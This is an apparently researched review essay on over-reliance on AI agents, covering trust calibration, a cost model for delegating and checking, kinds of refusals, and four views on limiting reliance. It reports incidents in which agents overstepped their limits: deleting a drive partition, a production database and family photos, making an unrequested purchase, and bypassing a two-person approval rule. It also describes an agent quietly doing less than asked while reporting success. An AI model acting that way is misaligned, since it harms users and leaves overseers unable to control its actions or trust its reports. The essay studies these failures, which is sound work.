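# Over-reliance on AI assistants that take actions, and how capability disclosure and refusals affect trust

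## AI assistants that act, and what it means to rely on them too much

An AI agent is an AI assistant that not only answers questions but also carries out actions for a user in software or online, such as sending email, editing files, running code, booking travel and paying for things. Over-reliance on an agent means giving it a task it is unsuited to, or accepting its work when it is wrong. Human-factors researchers, who study how people work with machines, have examined over-reliance on autopilots, ship navigation systems and factory controllers since the 1980s. Their subjects were mostly trained operators running machines with a fixed function. An agent's user is more often an untrained person typing a request in ordinary language, and the text box doesn't show the agent's scope, meaning the tasks that its developers designed, tested and authorised it to do. People send agents requests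 outside that scope, and companies and researchers disagree about whether the remedy is better information, more refusals, tighter restrictions or more practice.

### From wrong answers to wrong actions

An agent is built around a large language model, the kind of program behind chatbots, which takes in text and produces text. Developers connect the model to tools, which are functions that search for flights, read a file or send a message. The model reads the user's request and a list of available tools, plans a first step and outputs a call to one of them. Ordinary software runs that call and returns the result to the model as text. The model uses the result to pick the next step, and this cycle repeats until the model produces a final message for the user.

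Some steps carry far more risk than others. *AgentAbstain* (Liu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026), which tests whether agents hold back when they should, sorts tools into "lookup" tools that only read, "verify" tools that check a condition, and "commit" tools that change something. In one case, a traveller asks an agent to cancel an outbound flight and rebook a window seat on the next departure. Leading models cancelled the flight, found no suitable seat, and reported the problem accurately, but the traveller was left without a flight. A chatbot missing the same information would have given bad advice, which the traveller could have ignored.

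Ojewale and Venkatasubramanian (2026), in *Designing for Doubt*, give three reasons why such failures are hard to manage. First, many actions are hard to undo, such as sending a payment or deleting a record. Second, uncertainty compounds because each step builds on what earlier steps assumed. (If an agent gets each step right 99% of the time, it will complete a task of twenty independent steps correctly only about 82% of the time.) Third, the agent's decision to carry on is invisible. An agent that fills a gap with a guess usually leaves no record of the guess, so no one has a chance to object.

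In *When AI Agents Act on Our Behalf*, Wang, Zhu and colleagues (2026) looked for these failures in two public databases of AI incidents. They kept 695 cases in which a deployed system failed in its dealings with people, and sorted them into twelve failure modes, with some incidents falling under several. They class 453 of the incidents as low autonomy, meaning the user took part in each thing the system did. In the other 242, the system led the work while the user delegated, approved or watched.

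| Failure mode | Incidents | High autonomy |
|---|---|---|
| *While the agent works* | | |
| Unclear role: people do not know that they face an AI, or in what capacity it acts | 88 | 25 |
| Unclear provenance: users cannot tell where information came from | 224 | 40 |
| Limited visibility: users cannot see what the agent is doing, has done or will do | 38 | 19 |
| Insufficient control: users cannot easily pause, redirect or constrain it | 81 | 36 |
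| Boundary violation: the agent does more than the user delegated | 261 | 91 |
| *After something goes wrong* | | |
| Undetected failure: nobody notices the error before it spreads | 152 | 38 |
| No timely intervention: the error shows, but too late to stop it | 60 | 54 |
| Failed intervention or handoff: an attempt to stop the agent does not work | 42 | 17 |
| No effective repair: nobody can undo or correct the result | 42 | 20 |
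| *Over time* | | |
| Behavioural drift: the agent moves away from its role or the user's wishes | 56 | 13 |
| Overextended authority: permission for one purpose carries over to others | 44 | 28 |
| Unhealthy dependency: users lean on the system for support or judgement | 54 | 5 |

All twelve modes occur at both low and high autonomy, but they look different. A typical undetected failure at low autonomy is a consultancy report with invented references, which any reader could have checked. At high autonomy, it is a login check, written by Lovable's coding agent, that blocked the people it should have let in. More than 170 applications went live with the flaw.

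In other incidents, nobody could reverse the damage. While clearing one project's cache, Google's Antigravity agent deleted an entire drive partition with a command that bypasses the recycle bin. An agent in the coding tool Cursor deleted a company's production database and its backups in about nine seconds. A user asked Anthropic's Claude Cowork to tidy a desktop and could not see which files it was removing until it had deleted a folder with about fifteen years of family photographs.

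Agents also act in the user's name. A journalist asked OpenAI's Operator to find cheap eggs, and it bought a dozen for about $31 on his card. Amazon's Kiro agent inherited an engineer's elevated access, which let it bypass a rule that two people must approve changes. It took a cloud service in mainland China offline for roughly thirteen hours, cutting off customers who had never dealt with the agent.

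The counts reflect what reporters and database editors recorded, so they are weak evidence of how often each failure happens. High-autonomy incidents also come largely from recent years, so part of the contrast may be between older and newer systems. Still, the figure of 54 out of 60 for interventions that came too late is what we would expect if agents finish consequential steps before returning control. Wang and colleagues go further and argue that the model matters less than the set-up, meaning how much the agent completes between one point of user involvement and the next. For example, an Operator that could only report would have returned a list of eggs. Their argument is plausible, but it rests on an interpretation of incident reports. They propose testing it by running one model on one task under several set-ups, but did not do so.

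### Trust, reliance and calibration

The basic terms predate language models. In their 1997 paper *Humans and Automation*, Parasuraman and Riley called over-reliance "misuse", which shows up as poor monitoring and biased decisions. They used "disuse" for neglecting automation that would have helped, and found that false alarms commonly cause it. "Abuse" was their term for designers and managers automating a job without regard for the people who have to work with the result.

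Lee and See (2004), in *Trust in Automation*, open with one case of relying on automation too much and one of relying on it too little. The crew of the cruise ship *Royal Majesty* failed to step in when the navigation system malfunctioned, and the ship drifted off course for 24 hours before running aground. Operators in some paper mills rejected automated controllers that could have helped them. Lee and See define trust as the "attitude that an agent will help achieve an individual's goals" when the person is uncertain and has something to lose. Their "agent" can be a machine or another person. Reliance is what the person then does, which with an AI agent means delegating a task, approving an action or accepting a result.

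Trust affects how much people rely on a machine, but so do other factors. Someone may trust a machine but not use it because they have no time to set it up, and operators who doubt their own skill rely on an automatic controller more than confident ones do. Patton and Wickens (2024), in *The relationship of trust and dependence*, reviewed studies that measured trust and reliance, and found that the correlation between them across people was, on average, quite low.

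Calibration is the match between a person's trust and what the system can do. Lee and See call trust that exceeds the system's capability overtrust, and trust that falls short of it distrust. They also define resolution and specificity. Resolution is how much trust changes when capability changes, so a user who trusts a good system and a poor one about equally has low resolution. Specificity is how closely trust is tied to particular functions and moments. A user with high specificity might trust an agent to sort a mailbox but not to negotiate a lease. In the factory experiments Lee and See review, operators' trust was fairly specific, and a fault in one controller did not lower their trust in similar, independent ones. That result may not carry over to AI agents, because an agent presents every function through the same text box.

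Later researchers made these ideas measurable. Raees and Papangelis (2026), in *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance*, reviewed 22 experiments on AI-assisted decisions. Over-reliance means accepting wrong advice, and under-reliance means rejecting correct advice. Appropriate reliance requires telling correct advice from wrong advice and acting accordingly. These definitions fit agents less well because they are based on advice. *What to Delegate, What to Preserve* (2026) notes that handing over a whole task differs from taking advice, since the system also plans and carries out the steps. *Assistant or Actor?* (2026) adds that the user must now judge whether the agent should have acted at all, as well as whether the output is correct. For example, an agent could send a well-written email to the wrong client.

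Everyday definitions of over-reliance often treat trust, which is a belief, as the same thing as reliance, which is a behaviour. IBM's *Over- or under-reliance on AI agents risk for AI* (2025), an entry in the company's catalogue of AI risks, explains over-reliance as a user putting too much trust in an agent. The cases below show why trust and reliance need to be distinguished.

| User's trust | Agent's work | What the user does | Result |
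|---|---|---|---|
| High | Correct | Accepts it | Appropriate reliance |
| High | Wrong | Accepts it | Over-reliance |
| High | Wrong | Checks it anyway and rejects it | Appropriate reliance |
| Low | Wrong | Accepts it because a deadline is near | Over-reliance |
| Low | Correct | Rejects it | Under-reliance |

High trust appears in three rows, but only one of them shows over-reliance, while the hurried sceptic over-relies with hardly any trust. This mismatch also makes trust questionnaires hard to interpret. Beltrão, de Souza and colleagues (2026), in *How Much Trust is Enough?*, argue that designers should aim for moderate to high trust rather than the maximum, and they treat the answer "I trust it completely" as a possible sign of overtrust. Treating that answer as a warning is sensible, but a score alone cannot show that trust is excessive, because that depends on how reliable the system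 is.

### Four reasons for an agent to say no

An agent may decline a task because it lacks the means or permission, because a policy forbids the task, or because it is unsure. Each reason calls for a different response from the user, but if the agent says only "I can't do that", the user can't tell which reason applies.

Ojewale and Venkatasubramanian use the request "give Sarah a bonus", which can be extended to illustrate all four reasons an agent might not carry out a request. If the agent has no connection to the payroll system, it lacks the means, and the user must connect it or do the job elsewhere. An agent's ability to recognise this situation is called feasibility awareness. If the connection works but nobody has approved this particular payment, the agent lacks permission, and a person with the authority can give it. Ojewale and Venkatasubramanian want written rules, tied to particular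 tools, to determine which actions need such approval, so that the model does not have to guess from the wording of a request. If the user wants the bonus hidden from the tax office, a policy forbids it, and the user's approval cannot override that policy. If the company employs two Sarahs, or the user named no amount, the agent is unsure and should ask only for the missing detail. An agent may also comply in part, for instance by drafting Sarah's letter without making the payment.

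The eight situations in which Liu and colleagues want an agent to hold back fit this scheme fairly well. Insufficient tools and tool failure are a lack of means. Missing details, ambiguous instructions, conflicting constraints and conflicting evidence are forms of uncertainty. High stakes is closest to permission, and a risk that emerges partway through a task could fall under either permission or uncertainty. Liu and colleagues leave out policy refusals because other tests already measure whether agents turn down malicious requests. Five of the eight situations are visible before the agent starts, but the other three appear only during the work, when the agent may already have changed something.

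A policy refusal doesn't show how skilled an agent is. An agent that declines to hide a payment might be excellent at payroll, and a user who concludes that it is bad at payroll will under-rely on it. It is riskier to assume that an agent can do a job because it goes ahead with it, as the traveller left without a flight did.

### When delegating is worth it

The table of trust and reliance classifies each case by its outcome, but users must decide whether to rely on the assistant before they know the outcome, and a sensible decision can still turn out badly. According to Lee and See, relying on imperfect automation can be right once the effort of monitoring it is taken into account, even though it will sometimes produce a wrong result.

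A simple rule makes the bet explicit. Let B be the time that delegation saves, L the loss from an error that nobody catches, and p the chance that the agent succeeds, with B and L both in minutes. Doing the task by hand scores zero. Delegating without checking saves B every time and costs L whenever the agent fails, so on average it is worth

B − (1 − p)L.

Checking the work costs c minutes each time and catches a share d of the errors. Only the errors that slip through now cost L, and checked delegation is worth

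B − c − (1 − p)(1 − d)L.

If delegating a task saves 10 minutes (B) and an uncaught error loses 120 (L), an unchecked agent that succeeds 95% of the time saves an average of 10 − 0.05 × 120 = 4 minutes per task. At an 85% success rate, the average is 10 − 0.15 × 120 = −8 minutes. A user who believes the 85% agent is right 95% of the time therefore expects to gain 4 minutes per task but loses 8. Adding a check that takes 2 minutes and catches 80% of errors changes the 85% agent's average to a saving of 10 − 2 − 0.15 × 0.2 × 120 = 4.4 minutes.

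With these numbers, delegating without checking is best only if the agent's success rate is above about 98%. Between 67% and 98%, delegating and checking is best, and below 67% the user should do the task by hand. For the 95% agent, checking raises the value from +4 to +6.8.

Much depends on d, which reflects how well people notice an agent's mistakes in practice. For the 85% agent, a user whose checks catch less than about 56% of errors would do better working alone. Irreversible actions make the rule stricter still, because they raise L and because a check prevents the loss only if it comes before the commit step, such as before the agent deletes a database.

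The rule favors the human by assuming that people make no errors when they do the task themselves. If the user would also get it wrong 5% of the time, unchecked delegation to the 85% agent loses 2 minutes compared with doing it by hand, rather than 8. The rule also favors the agent by ignoring the time needed to fix errors the user catches. If fixing each one takes the 10 minutes that delegation had saved, the net saving from checked delegation drops from 4.4 minutes to 3.2.

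*Operators' automation usage decisions and the sources of misuse and disuse* lists three ways people can go wrong in this calculation: not recognising that they can choose between the manual and the automated option, misjudging what each is worth, and knowingly picking the worse one. Better information about an agent's limits addresses the misjudgement, but it doesn't help people who have that information and ignore it.

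Even a correct calculation can lead to over-reliance when somebody else bears the loss. *Delegation and Verification under AI* (Huang, Xiao and Vishnoi, 2026) models a worker who chooses how much to delegate and how hard to check, and an employer who cares about the results. For any given amount of checking, the worker's payoff is linear in the share of work delegated, so the best choice is to delegate everything or nothing. A tiny difference in checking skill can therefore switch a worker from manual work to delegation, or from checked delegation to unchecked. The worker may also be rational in delegating more than the employer would want. In the example above, suppose an employee bears only a tenth of the loss, 12 minutes instead of 120. The employee gains 8.2 minutes on average by handing the task to the 85% agent unchecked and 7.6 minutes by checking its work, so skipping the check is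 the better choice. The employer, who bears the full loss, loses 8 minutes on average each time the employee skips it.

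## Four views on how to keep reliance within an agent's abilities

Proposals for preventing over-reliance differ partly because their supporters have different users in mind. A user who overrates an agent might delegate less after learning its true success rate. But more information would not change the behavior of an employee who skips a check after correctly judging that it isn't worth the effort. Some writers want to inform people about an agent before they start using it, while others want the agent to state its limits when it receives a request. Some doubt that information will be enough and want to restrict the agent. Others argue for letting people learn from experience. These views overlap, and several of the writers below support more than one.

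### Inform the user

Supporters of this view treat over-reliance as a mistake about the agent. Their argument has four premises:

1. People decide what to delegate largely by what they believe the agent can do and how often it fails.
2. Those beliefs are often too favourable, because marketing and press coverage exaggerate what AI can do, and fluent answers sound right even when they are wrong.
3. Developers have evidence that would correct these beliefs, or could collect it.
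4. Users who receive the evidence will understand it and delegate accordingly.

*Guidelines for Human-AI Interaction* (Amershi, Weld and colleagues, 2019) condenses 168 recommendations from industry and research into 18 rules for designers. Guideline 1 is "Make clear what the system can do." Guideline 2 is "Make clear how well the system can do what it can do", which includes how often it may make mistakes. For an agent asked to give Sarah a bonus, following these two guidelines means telling the user whether it can reach the payroll system and how often it pays the wrong amount. Microsoft, where most of the team worked, says they help set the right expectations when a person first uses a system.

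Amershi and colleagues asked 49 people with experience in interface design to look for examples of the guidelines being applied or violated in 20 popular products, such as step counters, music recommenders and voice assistants. The products widely applied Guideline 1 but often violated Guideline 2. One tester rated a music app's phrase "we think you'll like" as a clear application of Guideline 2, which is generous because the phrase doesn't indicate how often the app is wrong. Testers also confused the two guidelines in five cases, and the team reworded them to make the difference clearer. The study tested whether the guidelines were relevant and clear, but not whether people who received the information used the products more sensibly. The products also had narrow functions. A step counter can list everything it measures, but an agent can't list every request that people will type.

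Manzini, Keeling and colleagues at Google DeepMind and Google Research argue in *Should Users Trust Advanced AI Assistants?* (2024) that users need much more than a statement of abilities. They consider trust justified when it is well founded in the evidence available to the user. That evidence should cover the assistant's competence (whether it can do what it is supposed to do) and its alignment (whether it serves the user's values and interests). Users need the same two kinds of evidence about the developer. For example, a holiday-booking assistant might be very good at booking but designed to favour airlines and hotels that have paid for privileged access, which its success rate would not reveal.

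Manzini and colleagues propose collecting the evidence at three levels, so that users have to take less on trust. At the design level, developers should test the assistant and study how people behave with it. At the organisational level, they should publish how they assess risks and which uses are appropriate. At the third level, regulators and independent auditors should check what companies report, because companies also have commercial interests.

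Manzini and colleagues hold a demanding version of this view, but they concede several limits. Regulators and specialists are the main readers of such documents, so the public benefits only if somebody explains them well. Documentation can suggest that a complex, autonomous system is trustworthy but cannot prove it. They also call their account speculative, since they wrote before the kind of assistants they describe existed.

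Accurate information may still be too general. Suppose an agent succeeds at 99% of routine bookings and 60% of unusual ones, and one booking in ten is unusual. Its overall success rate is 95%. With the costs used earlier, a user who knows only that figure should delegate every booking and check the result. But the agent's success rate on unusual bookings is below the 67% needed to make checked delegation worthwhile, so the user would do better to make those bookings by hand. To know that, the user needs information about the booking they are making now.

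### State limits at the moment of the request

If general information is too coarse, the agent could supply the missing detail itself. The argument for this runs as follows:

1. People need to know about a limit when they have a particular task in hand, and by then they may have forgotten the documentation or never have read it.
2. The agent has details that the documentation lacks, such as which accounts the user has connected and what the request leaves out.
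3. The agent can recognise when it lacks the means, the permission or the information to do the task.
4. A user who learns of the limit can supply what is missing, go elsewhere or drop the task.

OpenAI and Anthropic have each published a document on how their models should behave, and both contain parts of this view. According to OpenAI's *Model Release Notes*, the company added a section called "Be clear about capabilities and limits" to its document, the Model Spec, in August 2026. In October it reorganised the Spec around five values. According to Newsroom America's *OpenAI Updates Model Spec Around Five Core Values* (2026), honesty and transparency include being truthful about what the model knows, does and is uncertain about. Another value, human agency, means strengthening people's ability to understand, choose and act for themselves. OpenAI's *An updated Model Spec for more capable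 and beneficial AI* says models now take more consequential actions and need good judgement where their instructions give no explicit answer.

Anthropic's constitution for its Claude models says that Claude should decline openly, should not quietly do less than the user asked, and should tell users what it can't help with so that they can look for help elsewhere. The rule against quietly doing less matters most for agents. If a user asks an agent to check 200 invoices, and it checks 50 and reports no problems, the user will pay the other 150 believing that they passed the check. If the agent had declined the whole job, the user would at least have known that none of the invoices had been checked.

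Partial compliance can cause a similar problem. In September 2025 OpenAI changed the refusal style in its Spec to "safe completion", in which the model helps as much as it safely can instead of refusing outright. OpenAI expects this to make responses more helpful and transparent, but it will do so only if the model also makes clear what it has left out.

The same update introduced two principles for agents. An agent should act only within a scope that the user has agreed to, covering permitted actions, subgoals and costs. It should also prefer reversible actions and disclose irreversible ones. These rules are sensible, but the user's agreement can be implicit, and an agent can easily misjudge implicit agreement. For example, it could take a request like the journalist's, to find cheap eggs, as agreement to buy them.

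Unclear requests are therefore part of the problem. D'Oro, Drooff and colleagues (2025), in *ADEPTS*, a framework for agent design from Meta, point out that people give ambiguous instructions partly because they don't know what the agent can do. They want the agent to make users aware of its limits and to confirm the goal whenever uncertainty could change the outcome. Similarly, under Amershi and colleagues' Guideline 10, a system that is unsure of the user's goal should ask or offer a reduced service. Their early drafts had separate guidelines on telling users when to take control and on falling back to a human, but they merged both into Guideline 10 after finding few products that did either.

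Every question takes the user's time, so an agent that asks about everything is hardly worth having. Eric Horvitz, one of Amershi's co-authors, had proposed two decades earlier that a system should compare the expected value of acting with that of waiting for the user's input. If answering a question takes one minute and a misunderstanding wastes 120, asking saves time on average whenever the chance of a misunderstanding is above 1/120, or about 0.8%. To apply this rule, an agent needs a fair estimate of how likely it is to be wrong. OpenAI's *Our approach to the Model Spec* calls for agents to fill in missing details themselves while carefully controlling side effects, which also requires them to estimate how likely they are to be wrong.

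The third premise is therefore the weak point, and the companies' documents cannot settle it because they describe intended behaviour. OpenAI's published tests of how well its models comply with the Spec used only text conversations, though the company said it measures behaviour in agentic settings internally. The guidance also leaves hard cases open. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec*, found the October version similar to the old one in philosophy and practice, and complained that many of its new examples have obvious answers. Such examples give an agent little help in deciding whether a half-specified request is clear enough to act on.

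### Restrict the agent

Supporters of restriction can accept everything above and still doubt that it will protect someone who has been approving an agent's actions all afternoon. They reason from these premises:

1. Agents can take costly or irreversible actions that nobody foresaw, because developers cannot test every sequence of steps in advance.
2. Catching such errors takes close attention to a long and fast-moving stream of steps.
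3. People cannot keep up that attention, however well informed they are.
4. A limit built into the system still holds when the user is tired, hurried or mistaken.

Supporters disagree about what should replace vigilance. Some favour automated checks. D'Oro and colleagues want agents to enforce privacy, security and ethical constraints before and during a task, and they note that designers can also restrict the actions available to an agent. An agent whose tools reach only one project folder cannot wipe the whole drive, whatever its user approves. Anthropic has replaced some of the permission prompts in its coding agent with automated checks.

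Such checks work best when a rule can be stated exactly, such as a ban on deleting anything outside a folder. They are less useful for spotting that a well-written email is going to the wrong client. They also have to be hard to get around, unlike the approval rule that Amazon's Kiro agent bypassed. D'Oro and colleagues accept that restricting an agent to get better safety guarantees may leave it able to do less.

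Proponents of the other branch want people to keep a more active role. In *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop*, Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi (2026) start from what Lisanne Bainbridge called an irony of automation in 1983: the more a machine does, the less practice its operators get, and the less ready they are to take over when it fails. Mitchell and colleagues argue that this now applies to agents and that "oversight degrades the overseer". Supervising an agent takes attention, knowledge of the subject and an awareness of what the agent is doing, and prolonged use weakens all three.

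Mitchell and colleagues add that the damage could feed back into the agent, though they don't show that this has happened. Developers often treat a user's approval as evidence that the agent did well. A tired user approves quickly, so training on those approvals could reward confident summaries that are easy to skim, even if no developer intended it. Such summaries would make careful review rarer still.

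Besides giving the agent less autonomy, they would set out what it may do without approval, so that it interrupts people only for decisions that need human judgement. For important decisions, users might have to record their own view before they see the agent's recommendation. Employers could plant known errors in the agent's work to test whether people catch them, and give those who miss them a break or retraining. Staff would also regularly do the task without AI, to keep the skills they need to judge the agent's output.

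Some of their proposals concern incentives. The person who approves the agent's work should not be someone who benefits from its approval, and employers should drop productivity targets that discourage scrutiny. These are the measures that would influence the employee who saves 0.6 minutes by skipping a check. Mitchell and colleagues also name several drawbacks of their proposals. Tracking how long people spend on each review is a form of workplace surveillance, and managers could use the data in performance evaluations. Users may also dislike systems that make them think harder.

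The two branches partly agree. Mitchell and colleagues accept automated checks for anything that needs no judgement, but they worry that a user with nothing left to do will lose the ability to step in. Supporters of automation can answer that extra steps use up the user's already dwindling attention. Automated limits seem better for irreversible actions, because a hard limit works even if nobody is alert at the right moment. When success depends on judgement, as in the email to the wrong client, there may be no exact rule to enforce, and a person has to stay involved.

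### Let people learn by use

Restrictions and warnings also affect people who would have used the agent well. The case for relying on experience has these premises:

1. An agent's usefulness varies with the user, the task and the version, so any general warning or restriction will be wrong for many people.
2. People adjust what they delegate after seeing results on their own tasks.
3. They can begin with small, reversible tasks, where mistakes cost little.
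4. Failing to use a good agent is also a loss.

Mitchell and colleagues describe a version of this view in order to respond to it. In this version, people learned how far to trust search engines and autocomplete, and they will learn the same about agents. Designers who treat today's mistakes as permanent may therefore be designing for a temporary problem.

The loss from under-use can be large. With the figures used earlier, delegating to the 95% agent and checking its work saves 6.8 minutes per task, so someone who refuses to use it for 200 such tasks a year gives up almost 23 hours. Manzini and colleagues add that distrust may be concentrated among older people, or in communities that earlier technologies have disadvantaged. These groups would fall further behind if assistants come to improve people's education and work, or control access to public services.

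Mitchell and colleagues reply that agents differ from the earlier tools. A search engine returns results for the user to evaluate, while an agent asks the user to authorise actions partway through a plan that is already running. This is a good answer for payments and deletions, but a weaker one for tasks that the user can check at their own pace and undo, which is where supporters of this view would have people start.

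They also reply that agents are changing too fast for people to adapt. But out-of-date experience can make people underestimate an agent as well as overestimate it. Manzini and colleagues expect underestimation among people who know an older version of an assistant that has since been updated. Notifying users when a system adds or updates capabilities, as Amershi and colleagues recommend in their Guideline 18, would help, and learning by use would then depend partly on disclosure.

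A more basic difficulty is that people learn only from failures they notice. If an agent succeeds 85% of the time, about one user in five will see no failure in the first ten tasks (0.85 to the tenth power is about 0.20). Those users will have good reason to trust the agent more than its success rate warrants. Other users will encounter a failure without recognising it, as the people who launched applications with Lovable's faulty login check presumably did. Records of how much autonomy people grant an agent over time can show that their habits have changed, but not whether the new habits are better.

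### Is calibration the right target?

All four views assume that reliance should follow reliability. Benk and Sokol (2026), in *Trust Hinders Bidirectional Human-AI Alignment*, reject this as a general goal for decisions made with AI. They imagine a hiker at a fork in a foggy trail, with a storm coming. An AI tool recommends the left path because it is shorter, which is true. The hiker follows the advice, finds no trees to shelter under, slips on the wet ground and injures their head. The hiker was right to trust the tool about distance but was asking the wrong question. It might have been better to wait for the fog to clear, turn back or ask someone more experienced.

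Benk and Sokol base their argument on a distinction from decision theory. In a small-world problem, all the options and their possible consequences can be listed. In a large-world problem they cannot, and people may not know what they want until they have thought about it. Calibration needs a correct answer to compare the AI's output with, a standard that stays the same while the user decides, and a settled list of options and goals. Large-world problems often lack all of these. An AI tool may also change the user's preferences, and with them the standard the user judges it by. Benk and Sokol propose that people and AI tools work out together what the problem is and what is uncertain, with trusting the AI as one strategy among several.

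The best reply is that calibration needs a more careful definition. Benk and Sokol discuss a 2024 proposal by Guo and colleagues, who use statistical decision theory to compare a user's choices with those of an ideal user who knows the payoffs and updates beliefs rationally. Under this definition, a good decision can have a bad outcome, so the hiker's fall alone wouldn't prove that the decision was bad. Benk and Sokol answer that this works only when someone has already defined the options and the value of each outcome. They concede that calibration is useful for well-defined problems, but object to applying it everywhere.

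That concession applies to many agent tasks, because people can usually say in advance what would count as success in cancelling a flight, paying an invoice or clearing a cache. Benk and Sokol are also writing mainly about advice, where deciding whether to trust the AI can distract from the real choice, but someone using an agent does have to decide whether to hand over the task. Their objection is stronger for a request such as "sort out my finances", where users work out what they want along the way. The earlier rule for delegation depends on the agent's chance of success, which is undefined until someone says what success would be. Calibration is therefore a reasonable target only for tasks with a result that people can define and check.

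### The factual questions that divide the views

The four views rest mostly on claims about how people and agents behave, so their supporters could agree on all the relevant values and still disagree. Evidence on six questions would do the most to resolve their disagreement.

| Question | What depends on the answer |
|---|---|
| Why do people delegate too much? | If they overestimate the agent, information should help. If they are saving effort, or someone else bears the loss, they need different incentives or a restricted agent. |
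| Does disclosure change what people delegate? | Informing users is pointless if they read about a limit and carry on as before. It does harm if a warning puts them off tasks that the agent does well. |
| What do refusals teach? | A refusal helps if users learn which tasks are out of scope. It misleads them if they conclude that the agent is bad at everything, or that it can do whatever it doesn't refuse. |
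| Do agents know their limits? | An agent can state only the limits that it recognises. If it misses many, its silence gives users false reassurance. |
| Do users catch errors? | Checked delegation pays only if users catch enough errors, about 56% in the earlier example. If they catch fewer, the case for restriction grows. |
| Does experience help? | Learning by use requires people to become more selective with practice. If they only become more trusting, experience makes over-reliance worse. |

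## Why people give agents tasks they were not built for

People who give an agent a task it was not built for may overestimate what it can do, or they may know it could fail and think the time saved is worth the risk.

These explanations are hard to tell apart because they predict the same choice. Under the delegation rule given earlier, if an uncaught error loses the user 120 minutes, delegating a ten-minute task without checking the result saves time on average only when the agent succeeds more than about 92% of the time. For an hour-long task, the threshold is 50%. A user who gives an hour-long task to an agent that fails 40% of the time may have badly misjudged the agent, or may have correctly calculated that delegating saves time. Most experiments on the question test for mistaken beliefs, and they use AI systems that give answers, which are simpler to study than agents that act.

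### Beliefs that carry over between tasks

People may form a single opinion of an agent instead of judging it task by task. *Belief Updating and Delegation in Multi-Task Human-AI Interaction* (Biswas, Erlei and Gadiraju, 2026) tested this with 240 American adults. Each completed ten rounds of each of three tasks, in random order: spotting grammatical errors, planning a day's travel and answering questions about pictures. The researchers scripted the AI's answers to be right 30% of the time on grammar, 60% on travel and 90% on pictures. In each round, participants either answered themselves or let the AI answer. They then saw the AI's answer and the correct one, and estimated the chance that the AI would be right next time. Good performance earned a bonus.

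Participants carried some of their opinion of the AI from one task to the next. Rating its accuracy 10 points higher at the end of one task (on a scale from 0 to 100) predicted a rating 3 to 4 points higher at the start of the next. Someone who finished the picture questions thinking the AI was 90% accurate would therefore start the grammar task 9 to 12 points more optimistic than someone who had finished at 60%.

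Biswas and colleagues seem too strict in treating any carry-over of beliefs between tasks as irrational. A system that is good at one thing is often good at others, so its record on pictures is some evidence of how well it will handle grammar. Temperament may also explain part of the link, since each extra point on a five-point scale of general trust in automation was associated with a starting belief about 8 points higher. But temperament can't explain all of it, because the order of tasks was random and the AI's actual accuracy in one task also predicted participants' beliefs at the start of the next, apparently because it had shaped what they believed by then.

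Within each task, participants changed their beliefs in the right direction, but on average only about half as far as Bayes' rule required. Bayes' rule gives the belief that follows from a person's starting belief and the results they have seen. The correct change depends on how firmly the person held the starting belief, which Biswas and colleagues estimated by asking participants before each task what they would think after one correct answer and after one wrong answer.

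An example shows why this matters. Suppose a user starts out 80% confident in an agent, as firmly as if they had already seen it succeed at eight tasks and fail at two. Statisticians write this belief as Beta(8,2). The user then gives the agent ten tasks, and it succeeds at five. Bayes' rule adds the new results to the imagined earlier ones, so the user should now put the chance of success at

(8 + 5) / (10 + 10) = 0.65.

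A user who updates at half the Bayesian rate moves only halfway from 0.80 to 0.65 and ends at 0.725. If this user cares only about accuracy and would get the task right 70% of the time without help, they should stop delegating, because 0.65 is below 0.70. They continue because their own estimate, 0.725, is still above 0.70.

Users may keep giving the agent these tasks for some time. If it continues to succeed at half of them, the Bayesian estimate after n tasks is (8 + n/2) / (10 + n), which falls below 0.70 once n exceeds 5. The half-rate user's estimate moves half as far, so it falls below 0.70 only once n exceeds 20. Each of the roughly fifteen tasks in between has a 50% chance of success instead of 70%, so slow updating leads to about three extra failures.

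Participants in the study by Biswas and colleagues delegated more when they thought the AI was accurate and less when they were confident in their own ability. With confidence held constant, a rise in belief in the AI's accuracy from 50% to 80% was associated with an increase of nearly 80% in the odds of delegating. This is good evidence that beliefs matter, but the study did not vary how much work delegation saved, so it does not show how much effort matters as well.

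Biswas, Erlei and Gadiraju (2026), in *The Belief Update Gate*, later reanalysed the same data and found that the half-rate average combines two patterns. In 67.3% of rounds, the participant's stated belief did not change. When it did change, it moved on average by about 95% of the Bayesian amount. In the example, an average of 0.725 could come from one user who has moved to about 0.65 and stopped delegating, and another who is still at 0.80 and is not considering stopping.

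People who report the same number twice may still have changed their minds slightly, because people round their answers and may not bother to report small changes. The 95% figure also excludes every round in which the stated belief stayed the same, so it doesn't show that people are nearly perfect learners. But participants whose stated beliefs never changed were less accurate by the end of a task, off by 29.5 points on average, compared with 21.1 for everyone else.

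### What people infer from one success

Judging how well an assistant will do one task from how it did another is reasonable if the tasks are related, so it matters which tasks people think are related. Vafa, Rambachan and Mullainathan (2024), in *Do Large Language Models Perform the Way People Expect?*, collected 18,972 examples of such judgements across 79 kinds of task, including law, mathematics and moral philosophy. Participants estimated how likely an unnamed language model was to answer a question correctly, then saw its answer to a different question and could revise their estimate.

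For most randomly chosen pairs of questions, seeing the answer to one did not change what people expected on the other. When people did generalise, they were consistent enough that a small language model could predict which answers would change their expectations. The model also predicted that people would revise their expectations more often after wrong answers than after right ones.

These habits can make a more capable model do worse on the work that people choose for it. Vafa and colleagues illustrate this with two imaginary models. One can do only arithmetic. The other can do arithmetic and multivariable calculus but fails at single-variable calculus, which people learn first. A user who sees that the first model is limited will give it only arithmetic, and it will make no mistakes. A user who sees the second model solve multivariable calculus will probably give it all three kinds of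 problem. If the three are equally common, the model will get a third of its work wrong.

Vafa and colleagues then scored eight real models on how well people's predicted expectations matched the models' actual answers. For a user who delegates whenever success seems more likely than not, GPT-4 had the best score, 0.569. For a user who insists on 99% confidence because misplaced confidence would be very harmful, GPT-4 had the worst score, 0.379, and Alpaca, a much smaller model, had the best, 0.392.

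The gap between 0.379 and 0.392 is small, and it comes from predicted expectations rather than choices people made with these models. All eight models are long out of date. The imaginary example will stay relevant longer than the scores, because users can overestimate any model that fails at things its successes suggest it can do. People may be slow to correct such inferences. *Capturing Humans' Mental Models of AI* (2023) found that people expect an AI's different abilities to be highly correlated, even after seeing evidence to the contrary.

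### Judging difficulty by human standards

The user who trusts the calculus model is judging it as they would a person, since people who can do advanced calculus can normally do basic calculus. Dreyfuss and Raux (2024), in *Human Learning about AI*, call this "human projection" and tested it with 414 school mathematics problems. ChatGPT 3.5 solved 82% of them, compared with 67% for the average person, and it did no worse on the problems that people found hard. Yet the 911 participants who predicted its performance expected it to do worse on those problems. Difficulty affected their predictions about half as much as it affected other participants' predictions of a person's performance. Participants also lost more confidence in the AI after it failed an easy problem than after it failed a hard one.

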